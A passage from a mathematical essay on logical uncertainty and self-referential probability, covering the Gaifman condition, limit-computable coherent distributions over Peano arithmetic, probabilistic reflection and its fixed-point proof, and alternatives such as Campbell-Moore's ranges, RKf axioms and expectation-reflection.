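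They also rule out one-sided guarantees, such as an algorithm that produces lower bounds that converge to each probability. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" sum to 1, so a lower bound of 0.3 for "not φ" is also an upper bound of 0.7 for φ. The bounds would therefore close in on P(φ) from both sides, and the algorithm would compute it.

One way to resolve the conflict is to weaken coherence. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), a note from a MIRI workshop, describes a mathematician who keeps only a finite set of sentences in mind. Two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only if their equivalence can be proved using sentences in the set. The mathematician can then be unsure of a theorem whose proof needs sentences outside the set. But the probabilities depend on which set is chosen, and Hahn lists good behaviour as the set grows among the properties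 still to be achieved.

The other way out is to accept limit-computable probabilities, at the cost of not knowing how far off the current values are.

### The Gaifman condition and arithmetical truth

The Gaifman condition conflicts with limit-computability, and even with the weaker requirement that some formula of arithmetic define the probabilities. Mercier and colleagues reach this result through a problem Hilary Putnam raised in the 1950s. Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic with a language rich enough for scientific hypotheses. He also thought of such a system as the design for a learning machine, so its probabilities had to be accessible in some sense.

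In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir made the best-known attempt to meet both demands. They started with the language of arithmetic and added "empirical" symbols, such as a predicate for "the nth raven is black". They considered only models that contain exactly the ordinary whole numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication, so the models differ only in empirical facts such as which ravens are black. They required that any sentence true in all the models have probability 1, that probabilities add for sentences that are never true in the same model, and that the Gaifman condition hold.

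The first of these requirements gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. No formula of arithmetic can then define the probabilities. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences. If one did, the coding trick that produced Gödel's sentence would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. A formula that defined approximations to P(φ) within 2⁻ⁿ for every n would give us a formula of the kind Tarski ruled out, because φ would be true exactly when, for every n, the approximation to P(φ) lies within 2⁻ⁿ of 1.

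Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed to call a distribution definable if a formula defines its values on the simplest empirical sentences, such as "the third raven is black and the fifth is not", because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that these sentences contain nothing from arithmetic except the names of numbers. This kind of definability doesn't extend to scientific hypotheses, which were supposed to be the reason for having a rich language.

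Mercier and colleagues show that dropping the restriction to the ordinary whole numbers and asking only for coherence over PA does not remove the conflict, as long as the Gaifman condition stays. Coherence over PA requires the distribution to respect what PA proves, and its definition does not involve arithmetical truth. Their proof works through the arithmetical sentences in order of complexity, measured by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate at the front. In the table, F stands for a property that a finite calculation can check.

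| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is an x such that F(x) | Some number codes a PA proof of a contradiction |
| Π₁ | For every x, F(x) | Goldbach's conjecture: every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes |
| Σ₂ | There is an x such that, for every y, F(x, y) | Beyond some number there are no more twin primes |
| Π₂ | For every x there is a y such that F(x, y) | The twin prime conjecture: beyond every number there is another pair of twin primes |

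A finite calculation settles the simplest sentences, such as "17 is prime". PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence gives them probabilities 1 and 0.

The next case is a Σ₁ sentence, "there is an x such that F(x)". If it is true, F(k) holds for some number k. Then F(k) has probability 1, and so does the Σ₁ sentence, because F(k) implies it. If the Σ₁ sentence is false, every instance F(0), F(1), … has probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)". PA may be unable to refute the Σ₁ sentence, so coherence alone would allow it a positive probability. But the Gaifman condition requires its probability to be the limit of the probabilities of these disjunctions, which is 0.

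A Π₁ sentence is equivalent to the negation of a Σ₁ sentence, so additivity gives it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A Σ₂ sentence has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, F(x, y)". Replacing x with a particular number gives a Π₁ sentence, which has probability 1 or 0 by the previous step, so the argument for Σ₁ sentences applies again. Each further alternation of quantifiers takes one more round of the same argument, and every sentence has only finitely many alternations.

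In the printed theorem, the additivity condition multiplies the probabilities of two exclusive sentences instead of adding them. This must be a misprint, because the proof relies on P(not ψ) = 1 − P(ψ).

Only one coherent distribution over PA satisfies the Gaifman condition, and it has no uncertainty about arithmetic. For example, it gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines this distribution. Every limit-computable distribution has a defining formula, so no algorithm can approximate this one, even in the limit.

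Restricting the models to the ordinary whole numbers implies the Gaifman condition. Every object in these models has a name, so the models in which something is F are those in which F(0) holds, or F(1) holds, and so on. Their total weight is the limit of the weights of the finite disjunctions, as the Gaifman condition requires. Someone who wants definable probabilities therefore has to give up both the condition and the restriction.

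Keeping the Gaifman condition means giving up definability. Hutter and colleagues' distributions, which can confirm universal hypotheses, satisfy the condition but are not definable. They are still useful for describing how a reasoner who already knows all of arithmetic would ideally learn about ravens. A compromise is to assign probabilities only to sentences with a limited number of quantifier alternations, because a formula of arithmetic can define truth for any such class. But the probabilities would be computable only if the class excluded all unbounded quantifiers, which would rule out even Goldbach's conjecture. Mercier and colleagues reject this restriction as draconian.

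### What remains without the Gaifman condition

Without the Gaifman condition, limit-computable coherent distributions over PA exist. Mercier and colleagues build them with a method that goes back to the logician Adolf Lindenbaum. They start with the theorems of PA and go through a list of all sentences of the language, adding each sentence if it is consistent with what is already there and adding its negation otherwise. The result is a completion of PA. Giving probability 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to every other sentence yields a coherent, though extreme, distribution.

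No algorithm can decide whether adding a sentence is consistent, but an algorithm can guess that it is until it finds a contradiction. When it finds one, it switches to the negation and reconsiders all later choices. Its guess about the first sentence changes at most once. After that guess has settled, its guess about the second changes at most once more, and so on. Every guess eventually settles, so the completion is limit-computable.

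Conditioning has no effect on a distribution whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several completions from different starting points, such as "the first raven is black" and "the first raven is not black", and take a weighted average. A finite average of limit-computable distributions is also limit-computable. The method also works for arithmetical sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. Let C be "PA is consistent" and D be "PA with C added is consistent". Completions starting from "C and D", "C and not D", and "not C", weighted 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, give P(C) = 0.9 and P(D) = 0.7, as in the earlier example.

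However, every finite average is dogmatic, because some sentence consistent with PA is false in all the chosen completions and so gets probability 0. Abram Demski's prior, from *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), avoids this by choosing sentences at random. As Hahn describes it, the process picks a sentence at each step with a chance proportional to 2^(−length), ignoring any sentence that contradicts the earlier picks or follows from them. The probability of φ is the chance that the process ends up making φ true. If the process starts from the axioms of PA, any sentence that PA leaves open has a positive chance of being picked first, so its probability is positive. The prior is coherent, and an algorithm can approximate it.

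Demski's process does worse at learning statistical patterns. Hahn gives an example that he credits to Paul Christiano. Suppose a reasoner has a list of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences and learns that exactly 90% of them are true. It should then give each sentence a probability of about 90%. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each sentence it reaches until it has used up the permitted number of false ones, then makes all the rest true. It tends to reach the shortest sentences first, so it gives those a probability of about 50%. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later modification that samples computer programs instead of sentences.

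Mercier and colleagues hold that no limit-computable distribution is accessible in Putnam's sense, because at any finite stage the user doesn't know whether the current value is close to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. The same problem affects conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two such values. They consider the defence that statisticians also rely on long-run guarantees. They reply that large-sample theory comes with information about how quickly the error shrinks, and that sensible scientists trust it only when the rate is reasonable. No similar information is available here, because an algorithm that could always tell when its guesses were within 1/6 of the limit would be the sorting algorithm that cannot exist.

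This is a good objection to relying on convergence alone, but it does not show that the early guesses must be bad. If "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" comes early in Lindenbaum's list, the algorithm accepts it completely until a calculation refutes it. Another algorithm might give the sentence a probability of 10% until then and still converge to a coherent distribution.

Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening coherence instead, requiring only that a reasoner be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. Such a reasoner need not know a theorem before it has learned the steps that lead to it. Mercier and colleagues leave open whether a computable distribution can meet this condition and still learn in an interesting way.

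### Accepting only the simplest generalisations

The induction used the Gaifman condition at every level of complexity, which is more than the intuition about generalisation seems to require. A reasoner should grow more confident of Goldbach's conjecture, a Π₁ sentence, as it checks more even numbers. It can never check an instance of the twin prime conjecture in the same way, because a failure to find the next pair might only mean that it has not looked far enough. So we could require only that the reasoner's probability approach 1 for every true Π₁ sentence. In the limit, it would then be certain of the consistency of PA and of every other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

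Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this weaker requirement at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. In the abstract of their technical report, which MIRI released in December 2014, they consider an algorithm whose probabilities converge to limits that meet some plausible coherence conditions and equal 1 for every true Π₁ sentence. They conclude that the limits are arbitrarily low for some short, true Π₂ sentences. Such an algorithm will therefore come to accept all the true generalisations of the simplest kind but disbelieve some true sentences of the next kind.

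Accepting the true Π₁ sentences is easy on its own, since an algorithm can give each Π₁ sentence probability 1 and switch to 0 if it finds a counterexample. Combining this with even a little coherence is difficult. Two coherence conditions are enough to sketch the argument. "There is an x such that A(x)" must be at least as probable as each of its instances, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must sum to 1.

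A true Σ₂ sentence has a true Π₁ sentence as one of its instances, so its limiting probability is 1. A false Π₂ sentence is the negation of a true Σ₂ sentence, so its limiting probability is 0. The coding trick gives a sentence G that is true exactly when its own limiting probability is 0. Since the probabilities converge, the limit is 0 exactly when for every k there is a day n after day k on which Pₙ(G) is below 1/k, so G is a Π₂ sentence. If G were false, its limiting probability would be 0, which would make it true. So G is true, and its limiting probability is 0. G is not much longer than the program that computes the probabilities.

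The same problem affects ordinary sentences as well as contrived ones like G. An example is the family of sentences "program p halts on every input", one for each program p. These are Π₂ sentences, because they state that for every input there is a step at which p stops. The false ones all have limiting probability 0. If the true ones all had positive limiting probabilities, then "the limiting probability is positive" would pick out exactly the programs that halt on every input. That condition is Σ₂, because it holds exactly when there is a k and a day after which the probability always stays above 1/k. But by a standard theorem of computability theory, no Σ₂ condition picks out those programs. So some program halts on every input even though the reasoner's probability that it does goes to 0.

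With full coherence over PA, the assumptions contradict each other. The proof uses a switch that turns on when the algorithm's probability for a sentence S rises above 2/3 and turns off when it falls below 1/3. Because the probabilities converge, the switch eventually stays on or stays off. By the coding trick, S can be the Σ₂ sentence "from some day onwards, the switch is always off". If the switch ends up off, S is a true Σ₂ sentence, so its probability approaches 1, which would turn the switch on. If the switch ends up on, then "from some day onwards, the switch is always on" is a true Σ₂ sentence, so its probability approaches 1. That sentence is incompatible with S, so the probability of S approaches 0, which would turn the switch off.

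This explains the conflict that leads Garrabrant and colleagues to give up Gaifman inductivity. They attribute a second conflict to Sawin and Demski, which arises when full coherence is weakened to a very weak form but non-dogmatism is added.

Non-dogmatism fails more seriously here than when Hutter and colleagues allow "PA is inconsistent" to have probability 0, because the sentences with probability 0 here are true, and conditioning could never correct the mistake.

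Giving up Gaifman inductivity seems to be the smallest concession. The remaining doubt about a generalisation such as PA's consistency can be small, and it reflects a real gap in the axioms, because PA has completions in which every instance holds but the generalisation fails.

Keeping certainty about Π₁ sentences has more serious drawbacks. One can give up computable approximability, but then no amount of thinking brings a reasoner's beliefs close to the ideal ones. Or one can let the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1. This has some justification, because the usual betting argument for additivity assumes that bets pay out, and a bet on a sentence that nobody will ever settle does not. But a reasoner that gives 0.2 to a conjecture and 0.3 to its negation has no single probability to act on.

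## Can a probability distribution know its own probabilities?

Introspection and self-trust both require a reasoner to have opinions about its own opinions. To represent such opinions in a distribution P, we can add a symbol Pr to the language and read "Pr(φ) < 0.3" as the claim that P assigns φ a probability below 0.3. (Strictly, Pr applies to the code number of φ.) P(φ) is a number, whereas Pr(φ) is an expression used inside sentences. Coherence alone does not guarantee that the two match. A coherent distribution could have P(φ) = 0.9 and still assign probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(φ) = 0.1".

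Some further principle has to connect them. The natural choice is to require P to be certain of the exact facts about its own probabilities, but no coherent distribution can meet this requirement.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let p be a rational number greater than 0 and at most 1. The coding trick described earlier gives a sentence G for which the theory proves:

G if and only if Pr(G) < p.

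A coherent distribution over the theory must therefore give G and "Pr(G) < p" the same probability.

Suppose that, for every sentence φ, P assigns probability 1 to Pr(φ) < p if P(φ) < p, and probability 0 otherwise. If P(G) < p, then P assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) < p, so P(G) = 1, which is not below p. If P(G) ≥ p, then P assigns probability 0 to Pr(G) < p, so P(G) = 0, which is below p. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

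*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a commentary on the paper that resolved this problem, states exact self-knowledge as the condition that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, a < P(φ) < b exactly when P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1. A sentence G that is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1 refutes this condition. With a = −1 and b = 1, the condition implies that P(G) < 1 exactly when P(Pr(G) < 1) = 1, and therefore exactly when P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

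### Reflection with open intervals

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a coherent distribution can satisfy one direction of the condition. Their principle, probabilistic reflection, applies to every sentence φ of the extended language, including those that contain Pr, and to all rational a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

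MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain its own probability function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

If P(φ) = 0.73, for example, P must assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) lying between 0.72 and 0.74, between 0.7299 and 0.7301, and in every other open interval around 0.73. But it need not assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) being exactly 0.73. The principle also works in reverse for closed intervals. If P gives positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and P would assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) being outside the interval.

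Probabilistic reflection fixes the probability of G. If P(G) were greater than p, P would be certain that Pr(G) > p, so it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were less than p, P would be certain that Pr(G) < p, and P(G) would be 1. So P(G) = p. With p = 0.6, P gives G a probability of exactly 60%. Because G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.6", P also gives 60% to the claim that its probability for G is below 0.6, and 40% to the claim that it is 0.6 or more. (Logical inductors treat such sentences in a similar way, with prices that approach p.)

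This seems to require a number that is within 1/n of 0.6 for every ordinary whole number n but is not 0.6. No ordinary number fits, but a completion may allow nonstandard numbers that do. By the compactness theorem of logic, a set of sentences is consistent if every finite part of it is, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them. Any finite set of claims of the form "Pr(G) is within 1/n of 0.6" is consistent with a value just below 0.6. So some completions contain all these claims as well as "Pr(G) < 0.6". In them, the difference between Pr(G) and 0.6 is infinitesimal, meaning smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n.

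When p = 1, P(G) is also 1. P therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) is less than 1. This claim about P itself is false, although the error is infinitesimal.

This example also violates the Gaifman condition. The theory proves that any number below 1 is below 1 − 1/n for some n, so P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(G) < 1 − 1/n for some n. But for any particular n, P(G) = 1 is greater than 1 − 1/n, so P assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n. Every finite disjunction of the claim's instances therefore has probability 0, even though the claim itself has probability 1. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, points out that the construction of Christiano and colleagues fails the condition in this extreme way.

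As a practical example of the failure, suppose a machine presses a button on the first day n for which Pr(G) < 1 − 1/n. P assigns probability 1 to the machine eventually pressing the button, but for any given day, it also assigns probability 1 to the machine not having pressed it by then. Requiring probabilities that an algorithm can approximate already means giving up the Gaifman condition, but the conflicts described earlier allowed much milder violations, such as a probability of 0.9 for the consistency of PA.

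### Why such a distribution exists

The argument about G shows what P(G) must be if P satisfies probabilistic reflection. It does not show that a distribution exists that satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. Christiano and colleagues prove that one does, using a 1941 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani that later mathematicians extended to infinite-dimensional spaces.

Kakutani's theorem is about correspondences, rules that assign to each point x of a space a set f(x) of points in the same space. It guarantees that some point belongs to its own set, provided that:

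- the space is non-empty, convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points) and compact (every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in it);
- each set f(x) is non-empty and convex;
- f has a closed graph, which means that if the points xₙ converge to x, the points yₙ converge to y, and each yₙ is in f(xₙ), then y is in f(x).

The sentence G with p = 0.6 gives a one-dimensional example, where the space is the interval from 0 to 1. Let q be a guess at the probability of G, and let f(q) be the set of probabilities that someone who accepts the guess could reasonably give G. If q is below 0.6, G looks true, so f(q) contains only 1. If q is above 0.6, G looks false, so f(q) contains only 0.

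Whether any guess belongs to its own set depends on f(0.6). Under exact self-knowledge, a reasoner who accepts the guess q = 0.6 is certain that G is false, so f(0.6) contains only 0 and no guess belongs to its own set. Kakutani's theorem does not apply because the graph is not closed. The guesses 0.59, 0.599, 0.5999, ... converge to 0.6, and each has 1 in its set, but 1 is not in f(0.6). Under probabilistic reflection, the reasoner is certain only that Pr(G) lies in every open interval around 0.6, which leaves G undecided. So f(0.6) contains every number from 0 to 1, the graph is closed, and 0.6 belongs to its own set.

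The full proof does the same for every sentence at once. The points of the space are the coherent distributions over the extended language that give the theory's theorems probability 1. Each distribution is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence.

This space is non-empty, because we can put all the weight on a single completion. It is convex, because a weighted average of two coherent distributions is coherent. It is closed, because coherence is defined by equations that each involve only a few probabilities, and such equations still hold after we take a limit. Tychonoff's theorem implies that the set of all infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1 is compact, and a closed subset of a compact space is compact, so this space is compact too.

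The correspondence f maps each distribution Q in the space to the set of distributions that give probability 1 to every sentence "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which Q(φ) is between a and b. If Q belongs to f(Q), then Q gives probability 1 to every such sentence about its own probabilities, which is what probabilistic reflection requires.

We still have to check the conditions on f:

- The set f(Q) is non-empty. Any finite number of sentences from the description of Q restrict only finitely many values of Pr, and each of those values has an open interval to lie in. The theory's axioms do not restrict Pr, so we can pick rational values that fit. By the compactness theorem, some completion of the theory contains the whole description, and the distribution that puts all its weight there is in f(Q).
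- It is convex. If two distributions both give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.
- The graph is closed. Suppose that Qₙ converges to Q, that Pₙ converges to P, and that each Pₙ is in f(Qₙ). If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Qₙ(φ) once n is large enough. From then on Pₙ gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 1, and therefore P does too.

The last step would fail with closed intervals. Q(φ) could equal b while every Qₙ(φ) was slightly greater than b. Each Pₙ could then assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) > b, and so could their limit P, even though Q(φ) lies in [a, b].

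Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the point exists but doesn't give a method for calculating it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* adapts Christiano's proof and reports that convexity carries over easily, while non-emptiness becomes the crucial condition. Non-emptiness can be harder to prove partly because, if Pr abbreviates a formula of arithmetic instead of being a new symbol, the theory may prove things about Pr that contradict some of the descriptions.

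Researchers still use the same strategy for other self-referential objects. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) checks the conditions of the infinite-dimensional theorem for reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. There too, the correspondence either fixes a value or leaves it free, just as f leaves the value for G free at 0.6 and fixes it everywhere else.

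### Can the distribution be certain of the principle?

A distribution may satisfy probabilistic reflection without being certain that it does. When P satisfies the principle, it has outer reflection. Inner reflection concerns a sentence in the distribution's own language. Let R be the sentence:

Pr is coherent, and for every φ and all rational a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

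According to the *Walkthrough*, Christiano and colleagues already knew that a distribution with outer reflection cannot assign probability 1 to its own reflection principle. In fact, such a distribution must assign R probability 0. The proof uses G with p = 1, which makes G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1".

First, R implies that G is false. Suppose R holds and Pr(G) < 1. By R, Pr(Pr(G) < 1) = 1. Since the theory proves that G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1" and Pr is coherent, Pr(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. So if R holds, Pr(G) = 1, which makes G false.

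Every completion containing G therefore contains the negation of R, so P(G) is at most 1 − P(R). If P(R) were positive, P(G) would be less than 1. By outer reflection, P would then assign probability 1 to the statement Pr(G) < 1, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1. This is a contradiction, so P(R) = 0.

P gives R probability 0 because of the infinitesimal error that resolved the paradox. P assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) being infinitesimally less than 1, whereas R requires Pr(G) to be exactly 1. But R is true when read as a statement about P itself, because P is coherent and has outer reflection. P therefore gives probability 0 to a true statement about itself, and conditioning cannot change that.

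A distribution can have inner reflection without outer reflection. Suppose a distribution P₀ has outer reflection, and interpret Pr as P₀ over the ordinary whole numbers, assuming that the theory is true of those numbers. R is then true, so a second distribution that gives probability 1 to exactly the sentences true under this interpretation gives R probability 1. But the sentences about Pr that it gives probability 1 describe P₀, and some of them are false of its own probabilities. For example, it gives probability 1 to the sentence Pr(G) = 1, because P₀(G) = 1, but it gives G probability 0.

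Suppose an agent is considering whether to leave tomorrow's decisions to an exact copy of itself. The copy will take any action it is at least 99% sure is safe. If the agent already knows which actions the copy will consider, outer reflection works well, because the agent can predict each of the copy's probabilities with an infinitesimal error. Usually, though, the agent does not know what questions will come up, so it needs a general statement about how the copy's opinions work. R is the obvious candidate. An agent that gives R probability 0 cannot use R in its reasoning or start with a little trust in R and increase it.

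Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, creates a similar problem for agents that rely on proof. An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove, as a general claim, that everything its copy proves in PA is true, because by the theorem PA would then prove every sentence, including false ones. It could prove this about a copy that used a weaker theory, but in a chain of copies, each would then need a weaker theory than the one before. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the 2013 result, presents it as a new approach to this obstacle. Because outer reflection cannot be combined with a positive probability for R, the approach works for individual sentences but not for this general statement.

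A little tolerance makes individual cases of inner reflection unproblematic. For any fixed φ, a and b, and any rational ε > 0, a distribution with outer reflection is certain of this claim:

If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε) > 1 − ε.

If P(φ) is below a or above b, P gives probability 1 to the "if" part being false. Otherwise P(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε, so P gives probability 1 to "a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε". By outer reflection again, P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr assigns this sentence more than 1 − ε. But P can give probability 1 to each instance without giving probability 1 to the claim that they all hold, because P does not satisfy the Gaifman condition. The *Walkthrough* reports that the 2013 paper left open whether some weaker principle could capture the interesting behaviour of reflection and be both true of P and given probability 1 by P. Expectation-reflection,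 which concerns averages instead of intervals, is one candidate.

### Giving up coherence or restricting the language

Christiano and colleagues kept coherence and gave up exact self-knowledge. The philosopher Michael Caie argued for the opposite choice in 2013. As Campbell-Moore recounts, he used the case p = 1/2 to question probabilism, the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. He also argued that its usual defences, based on accuracy, calibration and Dutch books, fail once people can have beliefs about sentences like G.

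The accuracy argument shows the difficulty. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between a person's degrees of belief and the truth values, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A coherent person gives G some probability c and "not G" probability 1 − c. If c is below 1/2, G is true and the total is 2(1 − c)², which is more than 1/2. If c is 1/2 or more, G is false and the total is 2c², which is at least 1/2. An incoherent person who gives 1/2 to G and 1 to "not G" does better, because G is then false and the total is 1/4.

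The calculation is correct, but it rewards people for choosing a belief that makes the facts convenient rather than for responding to evidence. Betting raises the same problem, because stating odds on G changes whether G is true. Campbell-Moore (2016) suggests in her dissertation, *Self-referential probability*, that an agent should not bet with its credences (degrees of belief) in this case. If she is right, losing such bets is weak evidence against coherence.

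We could instead ban sentences like G. One way is to use a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can mention only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Another is to treat "the probability is at least a" as an operator like "not", which attaches directly to a sentence. A sentence can then still mention the probability of a sentence about probabilities, but the coding trick no longer applies. Robert Aumann and others took this approach in work on agents' knowledge of one another.

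Campbell-Moore objects that neither language can easily express ordinary generalisations, such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extreme degrees of belief". Self-reference can also arise by accident. In her example, a candidate named Smith announces that he does not have high credence in anything that the next prime minister says today. Smith does not know that he will win the election, which makes his remark about itself. Because the self-reference depends on the election result, no rule about the form of sentences could have excluded it.

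### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore allows self-reference and gives up the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. She extends a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975. Kripke starts with no sentences classified as true or false and classifies them in stages, first "Snow is white", then "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. The stages eventually reach a fixed point, after which nothing changes. The liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is not true, is never classified as either.

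Her version uses a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure over the worlds. At any stage, the lower limit on a sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is already settled as true. The upper limit is 1 minus the weight of the worlds in which it is already settled as false. For an ordinary sentence the limits meet. For G with p = 1/2 they stay at 0 and 1. If a fair coin toss is unrelated to G, then "the coin lands heads or G" is settled as true in the worlds with heads and unsettled in the others, so its probability is between 1/2 and 1.

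She makes introspection consistent by stating it with a truth predicate. The simple version is that if the probability of φ is at least a, then "the probability of φ is at least a" has probability 1. Her version applies only when the claim that φ has probability at least a is true in Kripke's sense. The claim that G has probability at least 1/2 never becomes true in this sense, so the principle does not require certainty about it.

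If the measures over worlds are countably additive, a suitable version of the Gaifman condition also holds, unlike in the construction of Christiano and colleagues. But a range of 0 to 1 gives no guidance to an agent that has to act on G. The method also uses the ordinary whole numbers in every possible world, so every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. It can therefore represent uncertainty about coins and other people's beliefs, but not about uncomputed digits or open conjectures. Campbell-Moore's complete set of axioms for it needs the ω-rule, which infers "for every n, F(n)" from infinitely many premises, so nobody could carry out all of its proofs.

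### Axioms for typefree probability

One can ask which basic laws are consistent for typefree probability (probability that applies to sentences about probability) instead of constructing a particular distribution. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) propose a minimal system called RKf ("Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite"). It contains the usual laws of finite additivity for Pr and a rule called Necessitation, which lets one infer Pr(φ) = 1 from a proof of φ. They also propose a stronger system for countably additive probability.

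They reject Factivity, the principle that if Pr(φ) = 1 then φ is true, because it is inconsistent with Necessitation. When p = 1, G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If Pr(G) = 1, then Factivity gives G, and so Pr(G) < 1, which is a contradiction. So Pr(G) must be less than 1. That proves G, and Necessitation then gives Pr(G) = 1. Rejecting Factivity is easy to justify for degrees of belief, because a person can reasonably be certain of an observation that turns out to be wrong. But Factivity follows from the principle that only necessary truths have probability 1, so RKf cannot include that principle, a form of open-mindedness, as an axiom either.

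RKf is also inconsistent with several principles of introspection. Suppose we add the axiom that if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1. RKf proves "if Pr(G) = 1, then G is false", so by Necessitation this implication has probability 1. If Pr(G) were 1, the new axiom would give "Pr(G) = 1" probability 1, so "not G" would also have probability 1, which is impossible. Pr(G) is therefore less than 1, which proves G, but then Necessitation gives Pr(G) = 1, a contradiction. The corresponding axiom for probabilities below 1 is also inconsistent with RKf, as is its converse. However, Cieśliński and colleagues prove that RKf is consistent with the principle that if Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1, then Pr(φ) = 1.

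They note that these results do not rule out a model of RKf in which the first introspection principle happens to be true for every sentence. The contradiction arises when the principle is an axiom, because Necessitation then makes its consequences certain. Outer and inner reflection differ in a similar way, since it is easier for a distribution to have a property than to be certain that it has it.

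Another of their results is that no consistent system extending RKf can prove that everything it proves has probability 1. Suppose a system S could prove this claim. By the coding trick, there is a sentence H that is equivalent to "S proves H, and Pr(H) is not 1". H contradicts the claim, so S refutes H. By Necessitation, S then proves Pr(H) = 0. From this and the claim, S proves that it does not prove H. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so S has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is inconsistent.

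For a sensible system the claim should still be true, because Necessitation gives each proved sentence probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a system could prove a conditional version, in which each sentence has probability 1 given that the system proves it. A reasoner that satisfied this version might be unsure whether S proves a conjecture and still accept the conjecture after learning that S does. RKf does not describe a reasoner with doubts about arithmetic, because one of its axioms gives a sentence without Pr probability 1 exactly when the sentence is true.

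Uncertainty about one's own probabilities also matters for Reflection, an older philosophical principle that requires a person's credences to match their estimates of their own future credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine the argument that people who violate Reflection are open to Dutch books. Critics say that this argument assumes people are certain of their present credences. Zollman and Dorst find that the dispute depends on whether people who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences anyway. Reflection compares a credence with an estimate, so unlike probabilistic reflection it does not require certainty that a probability lies in a particular interval.

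## What does expectation-reflection ask for instead?

Probabilistic reflection makes a distribution certain of each of its own probabilities, up to an infinitesimal error. Expectation-reflection requires only that the distribution be right about itself on average. For any quantity X, its expectation of its own expectation of X must equal its actual expectation of X.

Stating this exactly takes two symbols. Let E(X) be the distribution's expectation of X, which is a number. Let Ex(X) be the expression in its language that refers to this expectation, just as Pr(φ) refers to P(φ). The principle is:

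E(Ex(X)) = E(X).

Expectation-reflection covers quantities for which the theory proves an upper and a lower bound, because an unbounded quantity may have no finite average. For example, a quantity that equals 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has an infinite average. Probabilities of sentences are expectations, so the principle also requires P(φ) to equal the expected value of Pr(φ) for every sentence φ.

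### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a distribution's expectation of X is 0.4, and it gives even odds to this expectation being 0.2 or 0.6. The average of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, so the distribution satisfies the principle for X. But it assigns probability 1 to the false claim that its expectation of X is not 0.4. Expectation-reflection permits this mistake because the overestimate and the underestimate cancel out.

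Probabilistic reflection does not permit this, because it allows only infinitesimal errors in Pr(φ). The average value of Pr(φ) is therefore exactly P(φ), so probabilistic reflection implies expectation-reflection for sentences. The example shows that the converse fails.

The weaker principle still rules out many distributions, such as one that has P(φ) = 0.9 but is certain that Pr(φ) = 0.1. It also constrains near-certainties fairly tightly, provided that the distribution is certain that its probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If P(φ) = 0.99, Pr(φ) falls short of 1 by 0.01 on average. The chance that Pr(φ) is 0.9 or less is then at most 10%, because a larger chance of falling short by at least 0.1 would push the average shortfall above 0.01. If P(φ) = 1, the average shortfall is 0, so the distribution must be certain that Pr(φ) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, as the stronger principle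 also requires.

### Bounds for a self-referential sentence

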